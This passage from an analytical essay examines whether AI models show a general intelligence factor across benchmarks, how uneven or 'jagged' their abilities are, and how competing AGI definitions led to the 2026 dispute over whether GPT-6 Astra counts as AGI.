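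Studies of more recent models have also found one large factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the total variance. *AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) tested 83 models on creative tasks in six areas, including humour, storytelling and science, and found a creativity factor that accounted for 81.5% of the variance. On five tasks that people had also done, creativity was more general in the models than in the people. The 81.5% figure is partly a result of averaging, because each area's score combines several sets of tasks, which cancels out some of the quirks of each set and raises the correlations between areas.

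Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested whether four benchmarks that imitate paid work measure something that academic tests miss. The data came from a July 2026 snapshot of a leaderboard. It covered 421 configurations (models at particular reasoning settings), but only 96 had scores on all 12 benchmarks. The four work benchmarks did not form a factor of their own under the rule Zhu had fixed in advance. The first factor accounted for 74.5% of the common variance.

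These percentages are not all directly comparable, because some are shares of common variance, which excludes variance specific to a single test. Zhu also reports that the first principal component, which is similar to the first factor, accounts for 79% of the total variance. The usual figure for people is around 40% to 60%.

### Whether the factor is shrinking

Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, thinks the general factor in AI rose and then fell. He collected published scores for 39 models from 2019 to 2025 and grouped the models by period. On four benchmarks covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024. It accounted for 80% among seven models from the following six months, and for 64% among four later ones. The last period began with reasoning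 models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer suggests that laboratories had begun to specialise.

Four models are too few to show this, as he acknowledges. He also shuffled the scores to see how large a first component could arise by chance. With seven models, about one shuffle in twenty gave a first component of 64% or more, and chance components tend to be larger in smaller samples. So 64% among four models is compatible with either a strong general factor or none.

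His result for a set of five benchmarks is firmer, because the share fell from 92% to 77% with seven models in each period. Specialisation could explain the fall, but so could rising scores. The average score rose from 59% to 80% over the same time, and a benchmark can't distinguish well between models that are all near its maximum, which alone would weaken the correlations. Zhu's figure of 79%, from a larger sample nearly two years after the first reasoning models, also suggests that the factor has not collapsed.

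Krakauer also claims that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. After he removed the general component from the five benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations between them were negative. Much of this pattern follows arithmetically from removing the component. The five benchmarks count almost equally towards it, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average. Each model's remaining scores then add up to roughly zero, so a model above its average on one benchmark must be below it on another. If the remaining scores vary equally across five benchmarks, their average correlation must be −1/4, and Krakauer's was −0.24. The individual correlations may still show which benchmarks resemble each other, but the negative values are not evidence that any model gave up one skill to gain another.

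### Why the factor may mean less than it does in people

Samples of AI models mix older and newer ones, and this makes different abilities correlate, because a model from 2026 is usually better than one from 2023 at all kinds of tasks. The same thing would happen if a psychologist tested pupils aged five to eighteen together without adjusting for age. The older pupils would do better at almost everything, so spelling would correlate with long division and even with shoe size.

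Krakauer and Zhu adjusted scores for release date, which is like comparing pupils of the same age. Krakauer's first component fell from 90% to 77% of the variance among 19 models. Zhu's first factor fell by 14.9 percentage points, to 59.6% of the common variance. The 95% interval for that drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the data are compatible with no drop and with a very large one. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the drop was 24.1 points. Kearns similarly adjusted for model size, which reduced the average correlation between scores on his puzzles from 0.64 to 0.48. In all three samples, much of the tendency for scores to rise and fall together remained after the adjustment.

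Zhu points out that the trend over time includes real progress, which an adjustment for date removes. Whether to adjust depends on the question. Someone forecasting the abilities of next year's models should use the trend, but checking whether a new model that is unusually good at mathematics for its date is also unusually good at law requires the adjusted figures.

Shared training data is another possible cause of the correlations. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and training on more of it will probably improve a model at both chemistry and law. Similarly, a large library has more books on both subjects than a small one, even though adding chemistry books doesn't improve the law section.

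Developers also train for the benchmarks they know their customers look at. A rich laboratory can afford to work on programming, mathematics and customer service at once, while a poor one may fall behind on all three. Scores could then rise and fall together because of laboratories' budgets rather than anything inside the models. People could still use this pattern to predict abilities that laboratories want to sell, but it would be much less informative about an ability that no laboratory had tried to produce.

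The choice of tests also matters, because a factor drawn from text tasks with clear answers may be general only across tasks of that kind. Most benchmarks need answers that someone can mark quickly, which leaves out much human work. Zhu's main analysis omits the leaderboard's only benchmark with images because too few models had scores on it.

### What a test of transfer would need

Zhu went beyond factor analysis and tested how well AI models' scores on eleven benchmarks predicted their scores on a twelfth. Zhu repeated this for each benchmark, setting aside some of the models to test the predictions. For the four benchmarks that imitate paid work, a plain average of the other scores explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. The three factors had this small advantage under the linear methods, which fitted best. The average predicted better under tree methods, which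 repeatedly divide the models into groups to make predictions.

The result supports inferring one score from others, whether with one factor or three. Some of the success reflects general progress in AI, though, since release timing and scale alone accounted for 46% of the variance. The other eleven benchmarks included three of the paid-work benchmarks, so Zhu did not test whether academic scores alone can predict performance at paid work.

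Scores on two abilities could predict each other perfectly even if neither ability helps to produce the other. A laboratory that buys good training material for mathematics may also buy good material for law. Its models will then do well at both, and each score will predict the other. But a laboratory that trains only for mathematics might get no improvement in law.

To find out, researchers would have to train a model on one ability and measure others. They could train one of two identical copies of a model on mathematics and the other on the same amount of material unrelated to any of the tests. They would then test both copies on abilities that neither had practised, such as negotiating, planning a journey or reading diagrams. The second copy is necessary because any extra training might change the scores. The researchers would also have to check that the mathematics material contained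 nothing close to the other tests. They would need to repeat the experiment with other abilities, since mathematics might help with programming more than programming helps with mathematics.

If every score rose, that would suggest a single shared capacity, but Thomson's model would fit better if only some did. Scores might also fall if the new learning overwrote the old.

Kearns does not claim that his factors cause anything. He suggests another kind of experiment, in which researchers alter the circuits that they have linked to one of a model's abilities. If disabling the circuits a model uses for arithmetic also ruined its legal reasoning, the two abilities would probably share a mechanism. The factor studies include neither kind of experiment, so they show that abilities rise together across models but not that raising one raises the rest.

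### A shared factor with uneven abilities

AI researchers call large unevenness in a system's abilities "jaggedness". Haznitrama and colleagues found a good example when, after their factor analysis, they gave ten models, mostly from 2025, a game in which players open boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that can no longer contain one. The models received a full record of their earlier moves. On an easy version with pictures, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 out of 1, and its scores varied widely over three identical attempts. Eleven people who had to remember their moves averaged about 0.96. OpenAI's GPT-5 improved from 0.63 to 0.99 when the pictures came with text that contained no new information about the game.

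The best models matched or beat people on the text versions of this game and of two other psychological tests. One was Raven's matrices, the pattern puzzles that psychologists often use to measure fluid intelligence. On the picture version, models' scores had almost no correlation (0.09) with their average on standard benchmarks. A correlation from so few models is imprecise, but it is a reason not to assume that the general factor extends to tasks outside the set used to derive it.

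Models may be bad at a task even when a general factor extends to it, because a correlation doesn't depend on their average scores. Suppose three models score 60, 75 and 90 on a mathematics test, and 10, 25 and 40 on a test of reading diagrams. The correlation is 1, and a single factor accounts for all the differences between the models, yet every model scores 50 points lower on diagrams. If the average person scores 50 on both tests, the best model is far better than that person at mathematics but worse at reading diagrams.

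Someone who knew only the models' mathematics scores and how these correlate with diagram scores could work out which model was best at diagrams, but not whether any of them was good enough to use. Risk arguments usually depend on whether a system can do something, such as break into a bank's computers, and a system that is better at this than last year's may still be unable to do it.

### Measuring jaggedness

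Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose measuring unevenness against human performance. For each task, they take the model's score *x*, subtract the human average μ, and divide by σ, the standard deviation of human scores, which measures how widely people differ. They limit the result to a range such as −3 to 3 so that one extreme ability doesn't swamp the others:

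z = max(−3, min(3, (*x* − μ)/σ))

The jaggedness index, *J*, is the standard deviation of a model's z-scores across *N* tasks, where z̄ is their average:

*J* = √((1/*N*) Σ(z − z̄)²)

A model has an index of 0 if it is better than people by the same amount at every task, or worse by the same amount. The index compares the model with the human average on each task, so a model with the usual human strengths and weaknesses counts as smooth, even though people are uneven too.

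Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind illustrate the method with two of Google's models and two tasks, AIME 2025 (a mathematics competition) and ARC-AGI-1 (a set of visual puzzles). People averaged 6.24 on the competition with a standard deviation of 3.5, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2, so its z-score is (13.2 − 6.24)/3.5 = 1.99.

| Model | Mathematics | Visual reasoning | Average | Jaggedness index |
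|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, the index is half the gap between the scores. Both abilities improved from one model to the next, as one would expect if there were a general factor. The index fell because visual reasoning improved more.

The example shows that the index depends heavily on which people set the baseline. The mathematics baseline comes from experts, while the visual one is closer to ordinary adults. If ordinary adults were the baseline for both, Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics, and its index would be 2.01 instead of 1.50. The limit also hides some unevenness. A model could score 3 on every task, giving it an index of 0, even if it were slightly better than the best people at writing contracts and far better than anyone at finding flaws in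 software. Someone assessing danger would want to know about its ability to find flaws.

The index also depends on the list of tasks. Morris and colleagues suggest three kinds of list: cognitive abilities such as memory and reasoning, practical skills such as coding, and the tasks for which people actually use AI. A list of cognitive abilities is short and fairly stable, but it may omit abilities that people lack. Customers can interpret a list of practical skills more easily, but one European catalogue has about 14,000 entries. A list of actual uses reflects AI's effects on the economy, but only after they have happened.

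Particular weaknesses can disappear quickly. In the example from Morris and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41% on the visual puzzles, compared with a human average of 64%, but Gemini 3 Pro scored 75%. An old list of AI's weaknesses is therefore poor evidence of its current ones.

### Why unevenness might last

Better scores on familiar tests don't necessarily mean that an AI system is equally capable across tasks. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk from October 2025, Helen Toner gives four reasons to expect AI to remain jagged, or much better at some tasks than others, as it improves.

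The first concerns training. Developers can improve a model greatly by letting it attempt problems and rewarding correct answers, but this requires a reliable way to check the answers. A computer can check whether a program runs or a calculation is right, but it may take years to learn whether a business strategy worked, and even then it is hard to say why. Models have therefore improved especially fast at mathematics and programming.

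Toner's second reason is that some tasks depend on information that is hard to give to a model. A programmer can paste in an entire codebase, but a colleague of Toner's who manages grants at a university has to use several awkward websites, recognise which guidance is out of date and know whom to ask for an exception. The third reason is that some systems face opponents. An AI assistant for a scientist only has to help the scientist, but a military system has to work while an enemy tries to trick it. Finally, physical work differs from mental work, and many jobs that seem purely mental benefit from some physical experience. An event planner can do a lot online but may plan better after walking around the venue.

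The argument about training is the strongest reason to expect uneven abilities, because it describes a cause that operates while a model learns. It also gives reason to think that factor studies overstate how general the factor is. Tasks that are easy to check are good for training and easy to turn into benchmarks, so the tests over-represent the abilities that training improves most. The reasons about missing information and opponents are partly about where people can use an ability rather than whether a model has it. For example, a model that could manage grants well with the right information would be useless for that job without it.

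Toner thinks AI could eventually surpass people at most or all tasks and still acquire its abilities at very different times. She thinks people should pay more attention to the order in which abilities arrive and how much time separates them. She does not conclude that progress will be slow or harmless, and she grants that people who expect AI to fill the gaps in its abilities by doing AI research may be right.

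### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that people should expect AI to have an unfamiliar mix of abilities. A system with what they call "strange intelligence" is superhuman in some areas and subhuman in others, and may make a surprising error in the middle of brilliant work. They think a system's general intelligence depends on how many different goals it can reach in how many different settings. General intelligence, in their view, comes in degrees but has no single scale.

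The first of their two conclusions about evidence is that an obvious error does not prove that a system lacks general intelligence. People can't work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads or detect electric fields in water, and a creature that found these easy might think us stupid. This seems right about isolated errors. But a model that misreads half the diagrams it sees can't do jobs that depend on diagrams, whatever else it can do.

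Their other conclusion is that excelling at one type of task, such as an IQ test, does not justify assuming broad ability. The factor studies support this for a single test, since a high score may reflect practice at that test, but they make it less convincing for a varied set of tests. Zhu could predict a hidden score fairly well from eleven others, so a model that does well on all eleven will probably do well on a similar twelfth. This inference weakens as the new task becomes less like the old ones, and tasks that seem similar to people may not be similar for a model. For example, adding a picture to a game, which makes little difference to a person, made a large difference to several models.

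In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose measuring generality instead of intelligence. They define generality as a model's expected performance over a range of tasks, whatever produces that performance. But measuring it requires choosing the tasks and deciding how much each should count, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that every way of doing this is arbitrary. They think that for any scale that ranks one system above another, an equally plausible scale will give a very different result.

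Their objection is weaker when people compare models with one another. The average correlation between Zhu's twelve benchmarks was 0.79. If every pair correlated at that level, and two researchers each averaged six of the benchmarks with none in common, their scores would correlate at about 0.96. They would rank the models in nearly the same order.

The weights matter much more when comparing a model with a human. Taking the scores from Morris and colleagues at face value, Gemini 2.5 Pro is 1.24 standard deviations above the human average if mathematics counts for three-quarters of the total, but 0.27 below it if visual reasoning counts for three-quarters. Gemini 3 Pro is above the human average on both tasks, so its total is above average under any weights. Disputes about whether a model has reached human level are therefore hardest to settle while some of its abilities are above that level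 and others still below it.

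## Whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI: the dispute of 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Within a few days, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had both said that AGI had arrived. Some researchers denied it, and at least one thought it had arrived years earlier. They disagreed less about Astra's test scores than about what the scores would have to show for Astra to count as AGI. The argument had begun in February with a short article by four academics.

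### The case made in February

In a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that the language models of the time were already generally intelligent. One of the four was David Danks, who had disagreed with Machery about concepts. The four started from a common informal definition, that a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They accepted that any exact threshold is arbitrary but thought that people can recognise clear cases without one. For example, humans are generally intelligent and a pocket calculator isn't, however good its arithmetic.

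Johnson, in an article for the University of California, explains that they looked for both breadth and depth. Breadth means having abilities in several areas, such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, and depth means performing strongly within each. They sorted the evidence into three tiers:

- The lowest tier is basic literacy and conversation good enough to pass a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging text. In a 2025 experiment at the same university, judges took the model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans.
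- The expert tier includes gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields.
- The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They judged that the best models had reached the first two tiers. They did not require the third, because hardly any human reaches it.

Chen and colleagues devote much of their article to arguing that other supposed requirements are unnecessary too. They argue that a model's errors don't disqualify it, because people also misremember things and confidently repeat them. They say intelligence doesn't depend on movement, because Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They also say a system doesn't need goals of its own, since the Oracle of Delphi spoke only when asked a question. Critics also object that models need far more examples than children do. Chen and colleagues answer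 that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level is as good as one who took a year.

### What the philosophers objected to

In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Daniel Story argued that Chen and colleagues are inconsistent. They define general intelligence by the tasks humans can do, many of which need a body, but they also say that requiring a body is biased towards humans. A disembodied alien might be brilliant and still fail their definition. They could avoid this by saying from the start that controlling a body isn't a cognitive task, but then their conclusion would depend partly on where they drew that line.

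Tim Maudlin objects to inferring intelligence from behaviour alone. A vast look-up table with a good reply to every possible message could in principle pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. Chen and colleagues say that we judge other people by their behaviour and should judge machines the same way. Maudlin replies that we also know other people are human, which is relevant evidence. A shopper can usually tell by looking that a piece of fruit is real, but looking is not enough once the shopper knows that skilled imitators are making fakes.

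The wax apple is a better example than the look-up table for anyone concerned with risk. A table that could do everything a brilliant person can do would be just as dangerous as that person, whether or not it was intelligent. But a shopper who mistakes a wax apple for a real one will be wrong about how it tastes. Similarly, an employer who treats a model's law exam result like a person's may be wrong about the model's other abilities. The factor studies give some support for inferring performance on one text task from performance on a similar one, and much less for inferences beyond that.

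Kenny Easwaran picked out a different step, Chen and colleagues' assumption that humans have general intelligence. Chen and colleagues set aside the view that nobody has it as too remote from most discussion of AI. Vallor takes roughly that view when she compares general intelligence to phlogiston, so they leave her position unanswered.

The philosopher P. D. Magnus, who has also written on Boyd's account of natural kinds, argues in *Turing cycles* that human-level intelligence is a tangle of related abilities, so AI has it in one sense and lacks it in another. He also objects that the *Nature* article, although it distinguishes general intelligence from superintelligence, slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that makes people think of superintelligence and film robots.

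A tangle could still be a natural kind, since Boyd's natural kinds are also tangles of properties, held together by some mechanism. But if Magnus is right, people who define "human-level" differently should reach different conclusions about the same model, even if they agree about what it can do.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

Brockman made his claim at a press briefing for Astra's release. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report of the briefing in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but said it was not unreasonable to feel that the AGI era had begun. Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he described the term as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He went further in an interview, saying he personally thought "we're there".

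Huang was less cautious, writing on X on 6 September that AGI had arrived. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he credited Astra and promised more chips. On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns.

Huang had already said in March that AGI existed. According to Fortune (2026), the podcaster Lex Fridman had asked him when an AI would be able to start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. This is an odd test of general intelligence because almost everyone would fail it, and a program with one lucky product might pass.

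The psychologist Gary Marcus replied to the September post that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Forrester, a consultancy, sided more with Huang and accused critics of moving the goalposts. Marcus had helped write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, but he now referred to ten tasks from a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. One of them is writing a Pulitzer-calibre book, which tests exceptional talent rather than ordinary adult ability. Forrester has a point about that task, but critics can move the goalposts only if there was once an agreed goal, and Huang didn't name one.

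Nvidia sells the chips that OpenAI used to train Astra, and OpenAI sells access to the model, so both gain if customers and investors believe that AGI has arrived. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) sensibly argues that a company's interest in a verdict doesn't make the verdict false, but is a reason not to let the company set the criterion.

### What Astra can do

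AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) tried to supply the missing criteria by comparing Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed. These range from Turing's imitation game to the Wozniak coffee test, in which a robot must make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. The society, which supports AGI research, concluded that none is generally accepted. For some, including Turing's, it could cite only results from earlier GPT models.

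Astra's scores were very high in some areas and middling in others. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer. It scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of working through a text-only interface, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of automating work tasks.

Within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the famous question of whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. According to OpenAI, an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra formalised and verified it. Such a result is close to what Chen and colleagues meant by their superhuman tier. But the AGI Society points out that abilities spread across several systems don't all belong to Astra.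 A laboratory could have a different model for each task without having a general one.

### Four definitions and four verdicts

OpenAI's charter, first published in 2018, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This definition depends on what work a system can do, whatever abilities it uses. Astra doesn't meet it if "work" includes nursing, building and cooking, because Astra has no body. If "work" means only what people do at a computer, the answer is less clear. Astra's score of 41.4% on AutomationBench doesn't suggest that it outperforms people at most of this work, but the score is only the share of tasks it completed and doesn't compare it with the employees who would otherwise do them. Evidence that employers were replacing people with Astra across many occupations would be more direct.

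Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (2023) measures breadth and depth separately and leaves out physical tasks. A "competent" AGI performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. The paper rated the language models of 2023 one level lower, as "emerging". Astra has a good claim to be competent. It is far above the median in mathematics, and on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments without written instructions, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Settling the question would require scores from skilled adults on an equally wide range of other tasks.

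In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues compare a system with a well-educated adult on ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total. AGI requires 100%, so strength in mathematics can't make up for weakness in memory. The 2025 models they tested were especially poor at storing long-term memories.

OpenAI's systems now partly get around this by writing notes to themselves and reading them later. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman says that how a system remembers is a detail, as long as it can learn from its users and adapt to them. Hendrycks and colleagues disagree. They call it a "capability contortion" when a system's strength, such as reading very long texts, masks a weakness in memory. A person with amnesia who kept an excellent diary could hold down some jobs, which would be enough under the charter's definition,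 but a psychologist would still record a memory problem. Astra therefore fails Hendrycks and colleagues' definition if notes don't count as memory, and if they do, the verdict depends on its scores on the other abilities.

The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows. He designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure this. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. In November a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, raised these scores to 70.3% and 100%, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The gap between the setups is unsurprising, since a person who forgot their reasoning after each move would also struggle.

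ARC Prize, which runs the test, warns that a perfect score is not proof of AGI. Chollet wrote in 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create a test that is easy for humans and impossible for AI, and no score on an existing test can show that. Whether Astra learns efficiently also depends on what counts as learning. It works out a new game quickly, but only after training on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and its learning looks very inefficient if that training is included.

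| Definition | What it measures | Is Astra AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Performance at most economically valuable work | No, if physical work counts; otherwise unproven |
| DeepMind's Levels | Breadth, and depth compared with skilled adults | Probably, at the "competent" level |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten abilities compared with those of an educated adult | No, if written notes don't count as memory; otherwise unsettled |
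| Chollet | Efficiency at learning new skills | It passes the current test, but its training was inefficient |

Aguilera Briones had found a similar split before Astra came out, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. He or she examined the claim that AI was already AGI because it outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only a definition based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions like those of DeepMind, Hendrycks and Chollet did not, and an economic definition did not settle it. Aguilera Briones alone chose and scored the definitions, so another researcher might score them differently. Astra appears to have changed the result under DeepMind's definition, but the definitions still disagree.

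Better measurements would settle some of these questions, such as how Astra compares with office workers, but not whether a diary is memory or when the clock should start. For example, Chen and colleagues judge chess players by the level they reach, while Chollet would ask how much practice they needed. Both sides could agree on every game the two masters had played and still disagree about which was more intelligent.

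People who used the term before it became popular are just as divided. Musser spoke to three researchers for *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. Ben Goertzel, an AGI pioneer, had been using Astra and found that it only did faster what he could already do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another pioneer, thought a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do from less reading. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thought AGI had arrived with the first large language models, which were general even though they did most things badly.

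Agüera y Arcas also offers a reason why language models' abilities go together. A model learns to predict the next word of a text, and doing this well requires knowledge of whatever the text is about. In people, language is a separate faculty, and some people who lose it through brain damage can still play chess or do mathematics. He thinks language models have no such separation. If he is right, language is the sort of mechanism that Boyd's account requires, though it differs from whatever holds human abilities together. This would also suggest that the cluster covers only tasks presented in language. Some models did well at a game described in text but badly at the same game shown in pictures, which fits this idea but doesn't prove it.

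### Forecasts of different things

Predictions of when AGI will arrive depend on the definition too. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, uses "Minimal AGI" to mean an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. On 25 November 2026 he put the chance of Minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65% (Digg, 2026, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*).

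The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asked a panel about a much harder milestone, an AI that beats professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) in 2047.

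The forecasts are about two decades apart, but they are compatible, because an AI could match a typical person at typical tasks while remaining worse than the best tenth of judges or diplomats. The word "every" also matters, because it makes the date depend on the last occupation in which AI meets the standard. If AI's abilities stay uneven, that could be long after it has surpassed professionals in most other occupations.

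Legg's forecast is the view of one person who has spent his career trying to build AGI, whereas the institute's dates are medians from a panel of experts and superforecasters. The institute surveyed the panel in April and May, before Astra, so some of its members may since have changed their minds. We therefore can't tell from the two forecasts how much of the gap comes from the definition and how much from the people or the date.

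Aguilera Briones reports that an older survey of AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. The change of wording moved the median by 69 years, even though the two events sound nearly the same, since a job is made up of tasks. A forecast for "AGI" is therefore almost useless without a definition.

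### The case for setting the term aside

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) describe six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse. One is an illusion of consensus, in which people assume they share a goal because they use the same word. Another is "generality debt", by analogy with the technical debt that programmers build up when they put off difficult work. A laboratory that says it wants a general system can postpone deciding whether that means handling many tasks, accepting many types of data or coping with problems absent from its training.

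Vague goals also lead to bad science, because almost any impressive result can later count as progress towards them. Luck and financial incentives may then decide which goals researchers pursue. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite the pursuit of top benchmark scores as an example, and they suspect that even Chollet's tests encourage it. The remaining traps concern values and power. Choosing which abilities count as intelligence partly means deciding what matters to people, but laboratories present the choice as a technical question, and most of the people it affects have no part in it.

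They recommend that researchers pursue many specific goals and involve more disciplines and communities in choosing them. They consider the reply that AGI needs only a better definition, and admit that a careful one might avoid some of the traps, but they doubt it could remove the hopes and fears people already associate with the word. Taylor and Vickers make the same point about stipulated definitions in science. Brockman's briefing is an example of this, because he called the term fuzzy and still used it to welcome reporters to a new era.

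The computer scientist Yann LeCun objects to the word "general". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, which he co-wrote, questions whether humans are general and argues that AI should aim for superhuman performance through specialisation. It proposes judging systems by whether they can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do. This avoids defining generality by human abilities, but someone still has to decide what is important, and people would probably argue about that as much as they argue about AGI.

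The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has replied to such complaints that a destination can be clear from far away but vague once you get there. A driver a hundred miles from London can follow the signs without knowing exactly where the city begins. Similarly, in 2015 it hardly mattered whether AGI meant doing most paid work or learning as efficiently as a child, because AI was far from both and much of the same research would bring it closer to either.

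Irving's reply is a good defence of how people used the term in the past, but it is less helpful now that AI meets some definitions of AGI and not others. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but that "it hasn't played out like that at all". The answer to Blili-Hamelin and colleagues may therefore be that AGI was a reasonable north star when AI was further from it, but that researchers now need more specific goals.

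### Contracts and laws

For several years, a great deal of money depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI, because Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI existed. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces this arrangement to 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI and became its preferred partner for selling "pre-AGI" technologies.

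The charter's definition was too vague for this purpose. In December 2024 The Information reported that an agreement from the previous year used a financial test instead. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. This was easier to measure but had little to do with general intelligence, since a system that only placed advertisements could pass and one that designed cheap medicines for poor countries might never do so.

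In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI said that the companies' revenue-sharing agreement would last until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods were to end at that point or after 2030, whichever came first.

The companies removed the clause on 27 April 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence, no longer exclusive, now runs through 2032. Just over four months later, Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era. When they asked about a formal declaration, he pointed out that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract. Under the 2025 terms, his welcome would have raised the question of whether to call in the panel,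 with billions of dollars at stake for both companies.

Governments use similar words for different things. On 29 September 2026 a US executive order told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" when they mean AI. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order did not change the legal definition of AI. The new term therefore covers every system the old one did, including a program that only recognises handwriting, which no researcher would call superintelligent. Someone who reads in a federal document that an agency has bought a Super Intelligence system can infer almost nothing about what it can do.

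The European Union's AI Act instead regulates "general-purpose AI models". A model qualifies if it is significantly general, performs many different tasks competently and can be built into many other products. Developers must document these models, among other duties. The Act adds duties for models that pose systemic risks, and it presumes that a model does so if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. "Significantly general" is vague too, but it doesn't involve a comparison with humans, so regulators can apply the Act to Astra without deciding whether it is AGI.

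### Applying the tests for dropping a term

The first of Taylor and Vickers's two tests is how many theoretical roles a term plays. "AGI" has been a research goal, a company's mission, a milestone for forecasters, a condition in a contract and a warning, and each role has changed its meaning in a different way. Investors defined it by profits, and psychologists defined it by memory and reasoning. Some of these roles are commercial rather than theoretical, but they still affect what readers take the term to mean.

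Their other test is how much an argument depends on the term. The question of whether Astra is AGI depends on it completely. Someone who knew all of Astra's scores and how its memory works would learn nothing more about the model from being told it was AGI, only which definition the speaker preferred.

The term "AGI" does badly on both tests, but mainly in particular debates. It causes little confusion in the name of a society or a conference, where nobody infers a system's abilities from it. It causes much more in announcements, forecasts and contracts, and selective elimination would remove it from those. Practical substitutes already exist. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about performance in occupations, the EU counts arithmetic operations, and OpenAI and Microsoft now use calendar dates.

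## The argument that general intelligence is a real threshold

Replacing "AGI" with narrower measures would be a mistake if general intelligence is one thing and the danger begins when an AI system acquires it. A list of test scores could then fail to show whether a system has it. Yudkowsky has long argued that human abilities that look different have a great deal in common. Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), holds a stricter version of this view and bases a risk argument on it.

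### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky starts by comparing humans with other animals. Humans share about 95% of their DNA with chimpanzees and have brains only about three times as large, but they can learn far more kinds of things. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, while a person can look at both and imagine a huge dam with a honeycomb structure inside. The human and chimpanzee lineages separated only six or seven million years ago, and no early human needed to do physics, so humans can't have evolved a separate instinct for each of these abilities. Yudkowsky infers that some set of factors in the human brain helps with nearly all of them.

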